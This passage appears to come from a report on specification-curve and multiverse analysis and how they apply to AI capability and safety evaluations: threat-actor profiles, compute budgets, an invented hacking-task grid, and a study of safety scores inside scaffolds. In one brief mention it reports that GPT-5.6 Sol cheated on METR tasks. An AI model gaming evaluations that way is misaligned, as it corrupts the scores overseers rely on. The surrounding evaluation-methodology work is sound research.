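These tables show researchers what to fix. A clearer question about relationships would remove one choice and cut the number of data sets to 40 and 70. A hormone test for ovulation would make the definition of fertile days much less arbitrary. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse. They argue that preregistration doesn't deflate it, because a researcher who registers one arbitrary combination learns nothing about the others. A fixed elicitation protocol has the same limitation.

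Steegen et al. give no rule for combining the results into a verdict, but they suggest that averaging the p-values is a reasonable first step if every option is equally plausible. The average can then be treated as the p-value of a preregistered study whose specification was picked at random.

### How a specification curve works

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a similar method, specification curve analysis, at about the same time. They circulated it as a working paper, *Specification Curve* (2015), and published it as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, it differs from multiverse analysis mainly in the kind of plot it uses and in adding a statistical test of all the results together. The figures below are from the working paper.

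Their main example is a 2014 claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously and prepare less. Critics published four letters in the same journal, each arguing that a different analysis made the effect go away.

**The first step is to list the specifications.** The researcher writes down every decision needed to get from the hypothesis to a number, lists the reasonable options for each and combines them into specifications. A specification is reasonable if it is consistent with the theory, statistically valid and not redundant. For example, adding 1 or 1.1 to a variable before taking its logarithm gives practically the same analysis, so only one of the two belongs in the set.

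For the hurricane study, Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions: which storms to include, how to measure the femininity of a name, which regression model to use, what form the effect should take and what to control for. The original paper had excluded the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, as outliers. The alternatives included keeping both, dropping only Katrina and dropping up to three more storms that had caused extreme damage. Together, the five decisions gave 1,728 specifications.

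The second step is to estimate every specification and plot the results. The upper panel of the plot has one dot for each specification, ordered from the smallest estimate on the left to the largest on the right. Each dot's height is the estimated effect, here the number of extra deaths from a feminine name. The lower panel has one row for each option, such as "include all storms", and marks directly below each dot show which options produced that estimate.

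The height and slope of the upper curve show how large the effect is and how much it depends on the specification. A nearly flat curve means the choices hardly matter. The lower panel shows which choices matter. If the marks in a row are spread evenly from left to right, that option makes little difference. If they bunch at the left or right end, the option lowers or raises the estimate, respectively. Colour usually separates the significant estimates from the others.

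The hurricane estimates ran from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 pointed in the direction that the original authors had predicted, but only 37 were significant. Negative estimates required an unusual combination of options, such as leaving out the year and using the logarithm of the damage. Even a reader who accepted none of the critics' objections could lose the original significant result by changing almost any arbitrary choice in the analysis.

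**Step 3 tests the whole curve.** It estimates how often a curve like the real one would appear if there were no effect. No simple formula gives this frequency, because the specifications all use the same data and so tend to agree with one another. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore shuffled the names among the hurricanes at random, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They ran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets, then compared the real curve with the shuffled ones on three measures: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the same sign, and the share that had the same sign and were significant.

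Shuffling works when chance decided which cases got the treatment, as with hurricane names. For other data, Simonsohn and colleagues use bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the existing data. They also applied the test to an experiment in which researchers sent employers made-up CVs with distinctively Black names or other names, testing each of its two findings with 90 specifications.

| Claim | Median estimate | Estimates in the predicted direction | Predicted direction and significant |
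|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Applicants with Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

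They concluded that the callback finding was robust, the CV-quality finding weak and the hurricane finding not robust. For the hurricane finding, at least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, so the original study's significant result is very little evidence of an effect.

The middle column shows why agreement between specifications can be misleading. Ninety-nine percent of the hurricane estimates point the same way, but roughly one in six shuffled data sets showed the same agreement. The cells of an AI grid likewise all test the same model on the same tasks, so 72 similar scores are much less informative than 72 independent tests.

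The joint test also works with some badly chosen specifications. In the supplement to their 2020 paper, Simonsohn and colleagues report a simulation with no real effect, in which they used a regression model that didn't fit the data. Each specification on its own gave a false positive more than 40 percent of the time, while the joint test did so about 5 percent of the time.

The list of specifications and the plot carry over to AI capability scores, including pass rates, but the joint test needs a "no effect" version of the data. An evaluator who measures how much a model helps novices can create one by shuffling the labels that record which novices had the model. A plain pass rate has no obvious equivalent, because nobody doubts that the model can solve some of the tasks.

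### Forerunners and growth

Economists had similar ideas much earlier. In 1983 Edward Leamer proposed extreme bounds analysis, which estimates a regression with every possible combination of control variables and accepts a relationship only if it is significant in every regression. Few relationships pass, and in 1997 Xavier Sala-i-Martin relaxed the rule by using a weighted average across the models. In 2015 Patel, Burford and Ioannidis studied how much an estimate moves as researchers add and remove control variables, which is known as vibration of effects. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) group this work with multiverse and specification-curve analysis. Those two methods also vary many kinds of choice besides the control variables.

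Multiverses have grown to thousands and even billions of specifications, partly because researchers now vary the statistical model as well as the data preparation. Steegen et al. had expected most multiverses to be smaller than theirs. When there are too many specifications to run them all, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend running a random sample of a few thousand.

### Criticism, persuasion and inference

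In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026) separate three uses of the method. All three researchers had worked with it, but for different purposes.

Steegen et al. used multiverse analysis as criticism, to show what Durante and her colleagues might have reported if they had made other choices they already considered reasonable. The critic doesn't need to prove that anyone tried several analyses. Choosing the options is also fairly easy, because the critic can take them from the original team's own papers. The critic usually concludes that the evidence is weaker than it looked.

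Using a multiverse to persuade is nearly the reverse, because researchers run it on their own claim to answer objections in advance. Rohrer, Egloff and Schmukle (2017), in *Probing birth-order effects on narrow traits using specification-curve analysis*, asked whether firstborn children grow up to have different personalities from their younger siblings. A reviewer called the earlier literature "a complete mess". Some studies had found that firstborns feel more in control of their lives, others that they feel less in control, and others no difference. Rohrer's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* quotes a description of one study that found an effect only if "firstborn" meant the first child of that sex, and of another that found one only among very anxious people.

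The 2017 study used a large German household survey, with about 6,500 to 10,500 people for comparisons between families and 900 to 1,200 for comparisons within them. Rohrer, Egloff and Schmukle ran a separate specification curve for each of 11 outcomes. They varied, among other things, whether to adjust for age, whether to count step-siblings, whether to separate second children from third, and how many years apart siblings could be. They found no meaningful effect of birth order on life satisfaction, trust, risk taking, patience, impulsivity, political orientation or several other traits. For almost all the traits, the vast majority of specifications gave no significant difference, but some did. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out that the curves show which specifications a researcher could have picked to get almost any result.

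They also included one outcome for which they expected an effect, because firstborns had rated themselves slightly higher on intellect in earlier work. The specification curve showed this effect again. Without that result, a sceptic could have argued that the method could not detect small effects. A developer who claims that a model stays below a capability threshold in every cell of a grid needs a similar check that the grid would reveal an ability the model does have.

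Even a very consistent curve applies only to the data behind it. Participants in the 2017 study were 51 years old on average. A later study, *Birth-order effects on risk taking are limited to the family environment*, added American data and a much wider range of ages. Its specification curves showed clear effects on risk taking at ages 10 to 13 that disappeared by middle adulthood, a pattern that no choice of analysis could have revealed in a sample of adults.

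A specification curve also won't persuade readers who reject the choices behind it, and rival teams have published opposing curves from the same data. Researchers may leave out a multiverse analysis that doesn't support their conclusion, just as they can leave out an inconvenient robustness check.

The third use is inference, where researchers don't know which analysis is right and hope to find out from the multiverse. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman have the most doubts about this use, and it is how a regulator would be using a grid to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Experts disagree about what belongs in the set. The specifications may have different estimands (the exact quantities they are meant to estimate), so their results need not agree. Readers tend to treat the most common result as the most probable, which is often a mistake. A plot of hundreds of analyses also looks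 more conclusive than it is, and is much harder to criticise than a single analysis because each specification may have its own flaws.

They suspect that the method appeals to researchers partly because it lets them avoid saying what causes what. Researchers can instead run every set of control variables in the literature and report the spread of results. But the right control variables depend on what causes what, so the spread mixes sensible analyses with senseless ones.

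This is why they urge readers not to take the method "too seriously", although they still think it is valuable. They compare it to the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), which in practice understates the uncertainty because it ignores problems such as measurement error. Statisticians use the formula anyway as a baseline, and a multiverse can serve the same purpose.

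Multiverse analyses have quickly become easier to produce. In a February 2026 blog post, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Hullman writes that an AI agent can already repeat a published paper's analysis and generate a multiverse by varying the decisions. Researchers still have to decide which variations are justified, and Hullman sees no reason why they would agree more easily on a whole multiverse than on a single analysis.

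## Which configurations belong in the grid?

The main objection to multiverse methods is that researchers often pool analyses that measure different things. If one analysis estimates a drug's effect on everyone and another its effect on people over 60, a difference between them doesn't make either result fragile. An evaluator who puts a bare prompt and a fine-tuned agent with a large budget in the same grid may be making the same mistake.

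Del Giudice and Gangestad show how quickly worse specifications come to outnumber the best one. If an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is always better, only one of the 32 specifications (3 percent) makes the better choice every time. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4 percent. The median result then mostly reflects bad analyses, while the multiverse looks thorough because of its size.

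They also simulated a study of 300 people in which inflammation worsens depression, with a true standardised effect of 0.20. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, without asking whether each option made sense. The median effect across the 1,216 specifications was 0.01, and only 27 percent were significant, some of them in the wrong direction.

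Much of the distortion came from controlling for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and controlling for a shared consequence distorts the estimated link between its causes. Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the specifications they could justify. They assumed that researchers wouldn't know whether fatigue was a cause or a consequence of depression, so they built two multiverses of six specifications each, one without fatigue as a control and one with it. Without fatigue, all six effects were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16. With it, none was significant and they lay between −0.04 and 0.01.

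The two small multiverses show that the disagreement is about fatigue, which further research could settle. They can't show which one is right, because in a real study nobody knows the true effect.

### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain decisions

Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions into three types, based on whether researchers have reason, before seeing the results, to expect the options to differ. Options can differ in how well they measure something, which effect they estimate, or how precise they are. For example, one study of teenagers' well-being included more than 15,000 shortened versions of its questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that about 80 percent of the variation in scores on one full 25-item questionnaire was signal, compared with 14 percent for a single item. The same three types apply to decisions in AI tests.

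- **Equivalent (Type E).** There is good reason to expect the same answer from every option. Two paraphrases of an instruction, given to a strong recent model, usually qualify. Both can go in the grid.
- **Non-equivalent (Type N).** Some options are worse, or they measure something else. A biology test without web access measures what the model knows, and the same test with web access measures what it can find out. These belong in separate grids.
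- **Uncertain (Type U).** Nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or which is better. An example is the choice between a simple loop and a planning scaffold for a newly released model. The evaluator should run both and report them separately, as exploration.

AI evaluators can resolve some uncertain decisions more easily than psychologists can. Short et al. warn against ranking analyses by effect size, because a biased analysis can produce a larger effect than a sound one. But a model that solves a task with one scaffold and fails with another has shown that it can solve the task, unless it guessed, cheated or had seen the answer. A higher score is therefore evidence of better elicitation, although the highest of many noisy scores is also partly due to luck.

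Rohrer and colleagues think the three types are sensible in theory but hard to apply. Uncertain decisions are probably common, and running a separate multiverse for each makes more work for researchers and readers. Without preregistration, researchers could also call options equivalent when that supports their result. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that researchers must justify each classification with evidence or theory so that readers can challenge it, but this doesn't settle the disagreement.

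Del Giudice and Gangestad also had a stake in the question. Some of their examples of bad practice come from a multiverse analysis that other psychologists wrote in response to a paper of theirs on whether women's preferences for men's bodies change over the menstrual cycle.

Short et al. distinguish defensible analyses from equivalent ones. An analysis is defensible if it would survive peer review as the only analysis in a paper. Two analyses are equivalent if researchers could use either one for a stated purpose. Short et al. would accept every defensible analysis when the aim is to find out why a literature doesn't replicate, but they suggest keeping only equivalent ones when the aim is to find out whether one particular effect is robust.

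### Auspurg against Ganslmeier and Vlandas

Political scientists and a sociologist argued over the same issue on a much larger scale. Ganslmeier and Vlandas's *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (2025) examined how far findings depend on analysis choices. One of its four cases was the growth of welfare states in 33 countries between 1960 and 2016. Ganslmeier and Vlandas used every combination of 18 variables that earlier studies had linked to welfare spending, which gave 262,143 sets of control variables. They crossed these with seven groups of countries, three periods, six measures of welfare generosity, four ways of allowing for fixed differences (such as those between countries) and three ways of calculating standard errors. They ran 396,360,216 regressions in total and concluded that the results varied widely.

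Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist in Munich, responded with a letter in the same journal. According to her department's summary, *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (Quantitative Social Research, 2025), her main point is that robustness is better assessed "with a few thoughtful models than with billions of regressions". Rohrer and colleagues report that once she had chosen a clear estimand for her reanalysis, many of the original models were no longer justified, and that those models had produced much of the spread. The spread in the original study therefore combined uncertainty about the question with uncertainty about the answer. Auspurg and Brüderl had made a similar point in 2021 about a project in which many teams analysed the same data. The teams' results varied much less when Auspurg and Brüderl kept only the analyses that plausibly had the same estimand.

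Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, object that researchers don't agree on which models are justified. They argue that the fixed-effects model Auspurg favours can increase bias, and that including the wrong control variable can distort an estimate as much as leaving out the right one. Researchers could also reasonably test a theory about trade unions and welfare on all OECD countries, the European Union or only Western Europe. They point out that over 65 percent of the coefficients in Auspurg's restricted set were not significant, so even her models don't show that stronger unions reliably go with higher social spending. In a blog post, *Taking stock of welfare state determinants*, they say they had also repeated the analysis without specifications that had two common statistical problems.

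The 65 percent figure doesn't show that the models disagree, because models that all estimated the same modest effect could produce it if each estimate were imprecise. Ganslmeier and Vlandas also report that results varied far more with the outcome measure and the sample than with the control variables, and they doubt Auspurg's suggestion that the controls matter more. But this finding partly supports her wider argument, since an effect in Western Europe and an effect across the OECD are different quantities. Their study still works as a criticism of political science if researchers treat all these results as tests of one theory. Rohrer and colleagues accept mixed estimands for that purpose, but not for estimating an effect.

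Another option is to measure how much the estimands differ. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, treats each robustness check as a deliberately biased version of the main analysis and proposes a "robustness radius", which measures how far the checks' estimands are from the main one. Researchers still have to say which analysis is the main one. Krähmer and Young (2026), in *Visualizing vastness*, likewise begin a multiverse by naming a target estimand, such as the effect of gender on wages.

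### Three estimands for an AI score

An evaluator building a grid could be trying to measure any of three quantities. As before, S(c) is the model's score under configuration c.

- **The reachable score** is the highest score that an actor with a given amount of money and skill could get. If C(a) is the set of configurations that actor a could arrange, it is the maximum of S(c) over C(a).
- **The deployment score** is the average score in ordinary use. If w(c) is the share of use that takes place under configuration c, it is the sum of w(c) × S(c) over all configurations.
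- **Reliability** is how often the model succeeds when someone gives it the same task again under the same configuration. Each task i has its own success probability, pᵢ(c).

S(c) is the average of pᵢ(c) over the tasks, so it can hide large differences in reliability. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50 percent chance of solving each task. Both score 50 percent with one attempt per task. With ten attempts, counting any success, the first still scores 50 percent and the second scores 99.9 percent. The second is more useful to someone who can retry in private and recognise a success, but the first is more useful to someone who gets one attempt and knows which tasks it can solve.

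ARC Prize's twelve scores for GPT-6 Astra, from two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, form a small grid. The grid is a reasonable guide to the reachable score, which is at least 99.9 percent on those games, but a poor guide to the deployment score. The plain average of the twelve scores is 71.5 percent, which is only right if users are spread evenly over the twelve configurations. Adding another minimal harness with the same scores as the Standard one would lower the average to 62.6 percent without any change in the model or its users, while the highest score would stay at 99.9 percent. The grid gives no information about reliability, because a single score per cell doesn't show whether Astra would win the same game twice.

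Running 72 configurations five times each takes 360 runs per task. This is a good way to look for a high score, but measuring reliability takes more runs of a single configuration. If a model succeeds in all five runs under one configuration, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 45 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). If the evaluator used all 360 runs on one configuration and the model never failed, the limit would be below 1 percent.

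Most misuse thresholds concern the reachable score, because a malicious user will look for a configuration that works. Reliability also matters if a failed attempt would expose the attacker. The deployment score matters most for a product's everyday benefits and accidents.

### Using threat-actor profiles to choose configurations

The score a model can reach depends on who is eliciting it. UK AISI suggests using elicitation experiments to model different malicious actors. An evaluator can then include a configuration in the grid if the modelled actor could set it up. The actor profiles below are illustrations.

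| Actor | Prompt and scaffold | Compute | Checking answers | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Plain prompts in the developer's own app | A monthly subscription | Can rarely tell a good answer from a bad one | None |
| Skilled individual | Public scaffolds and some prompt tuning | Hundreds of dollars | Can test code, but not laboratory protocols | Openly released models |
| Well-funded group | Scaffolds built by its own engineers | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Employs experts | Any model whose weights it can get |

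The user's subject expertise determines how the evaluator should count repeated attempts. A group that employs a virologist can ask for ten protocols and pick the best, so pass@10 is a fair measure for it. An amateur who can't tell which protocol is best gets little more help from ten than from one. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the runs with feedback roughly match the group's situation, and the runs without feedback roughly match the amateur's.

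Fine-tuning requires access to the model as well as skill. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with modest skill can train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing requests. If the weights are private, users can fine-tune the model only when the developer offers fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. The grid for a given actor should therefore be different for open and closed models.

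If each actor can do everything that weaker actors can, their sets of configurations are nested, so running the largest grid once gives the reachable score for every actor profile.

Profiles can go out of date quickly. An amateur can download a good scaffold as soon as a skilled person publishes it, and compute gets cheaper. A developer that wants a low score could also assume an unskilled attacker with little money. Whoever sets the capability threshold should therefore choose the profile, and the evaluator should record it before testing.

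### What budget should a safety test assume?

The compute budget is the most disputed part of a profile. The benchmark's usual limit is the easiest choice and keeps results comparable with older ones, but nobody chose it with an attacker in mind. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing a model on a modest budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

An evaluator could instead raise the budget until the score stops improving. This could take a very long time on tasks like UK AISI's hacking challenges, where no model's score levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a score may level off because of a time limit or a cap on the number of turns, not because the model has reached its real limit.

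Some products have several compute budgets, so choosing the released product's budget doesn't always settle which one to test. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, is a mode that uses more compute per answer than the standard mode. Suppose a developer tests the standard mode and later adds one that uses more compute. The developer might say that the new mode needs no new tests because users could already have paid for more attempts. If so, the original tests should have covered the larger budget. If users couldn't have got the same results before, the new mode adds capability and needs its own tests. Either way, someone has to run tests at the larger budget.

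McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score as a function of compute and comparing models at matched budgets. They argue that both ends of the curve matter, because high-budget scores show what well-resourced actors could achieve and low-budget scores show how accessible a dangerous ability is.

An evaluator can also report the budget at which a model reaches the threshold. UK AISI's illustrative model, which goes from 5 percent success at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million, would reach a 20 percent threshold at about 14 million if each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of percentage points. At the price UK AISI paid per token, a run of that length would cost about $3. A regulator using that threshold could then ask which actors can afford $3 per attempt, which is nearly all of them.

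Safety tests need not assume an unlimited budget. If running the model costs more than hiring a person to do the same job, the model adds little to what a rich attacker could already do, so the cost of a human expert is a reasonable upper limit on spending for many tasks. The limit should be higher where few experts would agree to help, as with biological weapons.

### Keep scoring rules out of the curve

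A grid can also mix choices about how the model is run with analysis choices. For example, METR's three ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating gave very different time horizons from the same runs. Suppose an evaluator crossed these three scoring rules with 72 configurations and plotted all 216 results in one curve. The curve would be very wide, and readers could easily attribute the spread to the prompt or scaffold. The 216 results would also look like more evidence than they are, because they would come from only 72 sets of runs.

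An attacker can buy more tokens or write a better scaffold but can't change the evaluator's scoring rule. They might therefore reach the highest score across configurations, but not the highest across scoring rules. For example, METR's longest time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol counts cheating as success, but real targets don't usually contain an answer key.

Some choices are harder to classify because the evaluator makes them after the runs have finished. For example, the evaluator can calculate pass@k from saved runs, but it represents a user trying k times, so k belongs in the configuration. The choice to count a model's first, last or best submission also belongs there, because it depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer. Counting refusals as failures or leaving them out is an analysis choice, while fine-tuning the model to stop refusing is elicitation.

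The clearest layout fixes one scoring rule for the main curve and shows the effect of the other rules in a separate plot. Re-scoring saved runs takes almost no compute, so evaluators have little reason to leave that plot out.

### A test for admitting a configuration

Short et al. recommend checking whole combinations as well as single options, because two sensible options can make a bad combination. They also recommend documenting every rejected combination with a reason, and preregistering the process. For an AI grid, an evaluator can first write down the estimand and the actor, then ask these questions about each configuration:

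1. Could this actor arrange it, with the money, skill and access in the profile? If not, leave it out.
2. Would the actor keep using it after seeing how it performs? If it has an obvious and easily fixed fault, fix the fault first.
3. Do the parts work together? A scaffold that makes the model write a long plan makes no sense with a budget that runs out during planning.
4. Does it differ from the configurations already in the grid in a way that could change the score? If it only rewords a prompt, a few versions are enough.
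5. Could a user make this change? If only the evaluator could, it is an analysis choice and belongs in the separate plot.

Suppose the estimand is the highest score a skilled individual could reach on a hacking test with a closed model. A public scaffold with 50 million tokens per attempt passes all five questions. A fine-tuned version fails the first question if the developer doesn't offer fine-tuning. The benchmark's default budget of 1 million tokens fails the second question, because a hacker whose run stopped halfway would pay for more tokens. That budget would pass if the estimand were the deployment score and many customers used that setting.

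If it is still unclear whether a configuration belongs in the grid, the decision depends on the estimand. For the reachable score, the evaluator should include it, because an extra configuration can only raise the maximum, so a poor one just wastes compute. For the deployment score, the evaluator needs an estimate of how many people use the configuration, since an arbitrary weight would shift the average. For reliability, the evaluator should usually leave it out and use the compute to repeat the configurations that users rely on.

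## How is a specification curve for an AI model built, and what have the first ones shown?

An evaluator chooses which configurations belong in the grid, runs the model in each one, sorts the scores and plots them above the choices that produced them. The steps are easiest to follow in an invented example, where each choice adds a fixed number of points to the score.

### An invented grid of 36 configurations

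Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a skilled individual could do with a new model on 200 hacking tasks. The capability threshold is a score of 50 percent. In the weakest configuration the model solves 24 percent of the tasks, and better options raise that score.

| Dimension | Options, with the points each adds |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | simple 0, middle 8, strong 16 |
| Prompt | plain 0, middle 2, best 5 |
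| Sampling | one attempt per task 0, repeated attempts 6 |
| Fine-tuning | none 0, on hacking tasks 7 |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 configurations, and each one's score is 24 plus its four additions. The scores run from 24 to 58 percent, with a median of 40.5. Six configurations score at or above the threshold.

An evaluator with a fixed protocol might have registered the middle scaffold, the middle prompt, one attempt per task and no fine-tuning. Few reviewers would question this sensible choice, which gives a score of 24 + 8 + 2 = 34 percent. On 200 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for that score is about 27 to 41 percent, well below the threshold. But the interval covers only chance variation in the tasks and answers, not the choice of configuration. Of the other 35 configurations, 27 score higher, and the best scores 24 points higher, so the elicitation gap is at least 24 points.

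These are the lowest score, the fixed protocol and the six configurations that reach the threshold:

| Position in the curve | Score | Scaffold | Prompt | Sampling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | simple | plain | one attempt | none |
| 9 (fixed protocol) | 34% | middle | middle | one attempt | none |
| 31 | 50% | middle | best | repeated | yes |
| 32 | 51% | strong | best | repeated | none |
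| 33 | 52% | strong | best | one attempt | yes |
| 34 | 53% | strong | plain | repeated | yes |
| 35 | 55% | strong | middle | repeated | yes |
| 36 | 58% | strong | best | repeated | yes |

### What the plot looks like

The upper panel has 36 dots that rise from 24 percent on the left to 58 percent on the right. Neighbouring dots are never more than 3 percentage points apart, so the curve has no jumps. A horizontal line marks the 50 percent threshold, and the last six dots lie on or above it. The evaluator should also mark the fixed protocol's dot, the ninth from the left, so that readers can see where its single score falls.

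Each dot needs an error bar, which extends up to 7 points either way with 200 tasks and one attempt at each. The exact order of neighbouring dots therefore means little, and the configuration that scores 50 percent could easily land above or below the threshold on a new set of tasks.

The lower panel has ten rows, one for each option. The marks for the simple scaffold all fall in the 21 leftmost positions, and those for the strong scaffold all fall in the 20 rightmost. The marks for the plain prompt are spread from position 1 to 34, because the prompt makes little difference.

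The right-hand end of the lower panel is the most useful part for a safety team. Five of the six configurations that reach the threshold include fine-tuning. If the developer doesn't offer fine-tuning and keeps the model's weights private, 18 configurations remain and only one reaches 50 percent. No configuration with the simple scaffold gets above 42 percent.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) plots 4,392 analyses of survey data on immigration and support for welfare. AI agents carried out the analyses, so the curve describes their choices as analysts, not their test scores. The plot adds a third panel to the usual two, showing each option's odds ratio for reaching a positive conclusion, adjusted for the other choices. This panel helps readers find the influential options, which are hard to pick out by eye from thousands of tiny marks.

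### Which choices produce the spread?

A variance decomposition divides the spread of the scores among the dimensions. For each dimension, the evaluator averages the scores for each option, takes each average's distance from the overall mean, squares the distances and averages them:

V(d) = average over the options o of (mean score with o − overall mean)²

The share of dimension d, which statisticians call eta-squared (η²), is V(d) divided by the variance of all the scores. In the invented grid, the three scaffolds average 32.8, 40.8 and 48.8 percent, and the overall mean is 40.8. The variance due to the scaffold is therefore (8² + 0² + 8²) / 3 = 42.67.

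| Dimension | Variance (points squared) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 42.67 | 63% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.25 | 18% |
| Sampling | 9.00 | 13% |
| Prompt | 4.22 | 6% |
| All 36 scores | 68.14 | 100% |

The shares depend on which options the evaluator included. Without the simple scaffold, the share for scaffold choice falls from 63 to 39 percent, although the model hasn't changed. A share therefore describes the grid, not how much scaffolds matter in general. A developer that wanted scaffold choice to look unimportant could include only three similar scaffolds.

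The example also leaves out interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose the strong scaffold already makes the model retry failed tasks, so repeated attempts add nothing with that scaffold but still add 6 points with the other two. The highest score then falls from 58 to 52 percent, and the number of configurations at or above the threshold falls from six to three, although the interaction between scaffold and sampling accounts for only 4 percent of the variance. An evaluator who treated the interaction as negligible and predicted the top score by adding up the average effect of each choice would get about 54 percent instead of 52.

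Real grids can have larger interactions. The harness accounts for 85 percent of the variance in ARC Prize's twelve scores for GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort for 8 percent, and the interaction between them for 7 percent. But there is only one score per cell, and an evaluator needs at least two runs per cell to tell an interaction from chance variation.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, no single option fully separated the positive findings from the negative ones. The direction of the conclusion depended on combinations of choices.

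### What replaces the joint test

The joint test in specification curve analysis compares the observed curve with curves from data with no effect. A capability score, such as 34 percent, isn't a difference between two groups, so the evaluator has no group labels to shuffle and can't make that comparison.

The right replacement depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To judge whether a model is below a threshold, the evaluator can choose a summary of the curve in advance and compare it with the threshold. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that researchers can preregister the whole multiverse together with a rule for combining the results. One such rule is to take the worst case, which for a dangerous capability is the highest score.

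Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty of the summary. The evaluator draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates all 36 scores on that draw. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range for the median, the highest score and the number of configurations that reach the threshold. Drawing whole tasks preserves the correlation between the scores, since a task that is hard in one configuration is usually hard in the others.

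The original test carries over almost unchanged to the question of whether a new model is more capable than an older one. The null hypothesis is that the two models are equally good. The evaluator runs both through the same grid, then tosses a coin for each task to decide whether to swap the two models' results. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a gap between the curves would arise by chance. The comparison is useful because developers often argue that a new model is safe by comparing it with an older one.

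The same method tests whether a particular choice matters. To test the scaffold, the evaluator shuffles the scaffold labels within each task and checks whether the real spread between scaffolds is larger than the spread after shuffling. A significant result shows only that the scaffold made some difference, and with enough tasks even a tiny difference is significant.

### Gringras's study of scaffolds and safety

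In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied these methods to models inside scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model. Safety benchmark scores usually come from sending a question straight to the model, and Gringras tested whether those scores still hold inside a scaffold. Gringras preregistered the main design on the Open Science Framework, a public registry.

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each answered the questions in four ways:

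- **Direct call.** The model got the question with a standard instruction and answered once.
- **ReAct.** The model could work in up to five rounds and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt.
- **Multi-agent.** A second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and the first copy could revise it once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model split the question into parts, separate copies answered one part each, and a final call combined their answers. Only the final call and the call that split the question saw the original wording.

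The four benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones (XSTest with OR-Bench), and sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds. They had 2,617 questions in total, so the full design gave 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

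Overall, 75.9 percent of answers were safe with a direct call, 75.1 with ReAct, 75.0 with multi-agent and 68.6 with map-reduce. Gringras used an equivalence test to decide whether the small drops mattered. Under this test, an effect is negligible if its 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within a margin set in advance, here 2 points either way. ReAct's interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points, so its effect was statistically significant but negligible. A developer could use the same test to show that a new scaffold leaves a capability score practically unchanged. A finding of "no significant difference" wouldn't show this, because with few tasks, a test can easily fail to detect a real difference.

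#### The two curves

The primary specification curve has 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks (all four, without sycophancy, without XSTest), three sets of models (all six, without Opus, without DeepSeek) and two ways of treating answers that the software couldn't read (counting them as unsafe or leaving them out). For each scaffold, the upper panel shows an odds ratio that compares the odds of a safe answer using the scaffold with the odds using a direct call.

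Map-reduce made safe answers less likely in all 18 specifications, and every estimate was significant. The odds ratios ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, with a median of 0.62. The exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 specifications, 256 of which include map-reduce. The odds ratio was below 1 in 249 of those 256, and the drop in safety was significant in 233.

Results for the multi-agent scaffold were less consistent. The main analysis found a small but significant drop of 0.8 points, but 74.2 percent of specifications in the exploratory curve showed a significant improvement in safety. A paper that used a single specification could have reported either result.

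Gringras's registered plan called for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 shuffles, but the final paper reports 18 specifications and no shuffles. It lists this change among its departures from the plan and warns that the number of significant specifications is not a test of the whole curve. The joint test, which relies on the shuffles, would suit this study because "the scaffold makes no difference" is a natural null hypothesis. Without that test, significant results in all 18 specifications are weaker evidence than they sound, since the specifications reuse largely the same answers.

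#### Two models that moved in opposite directions

The averages hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion was:

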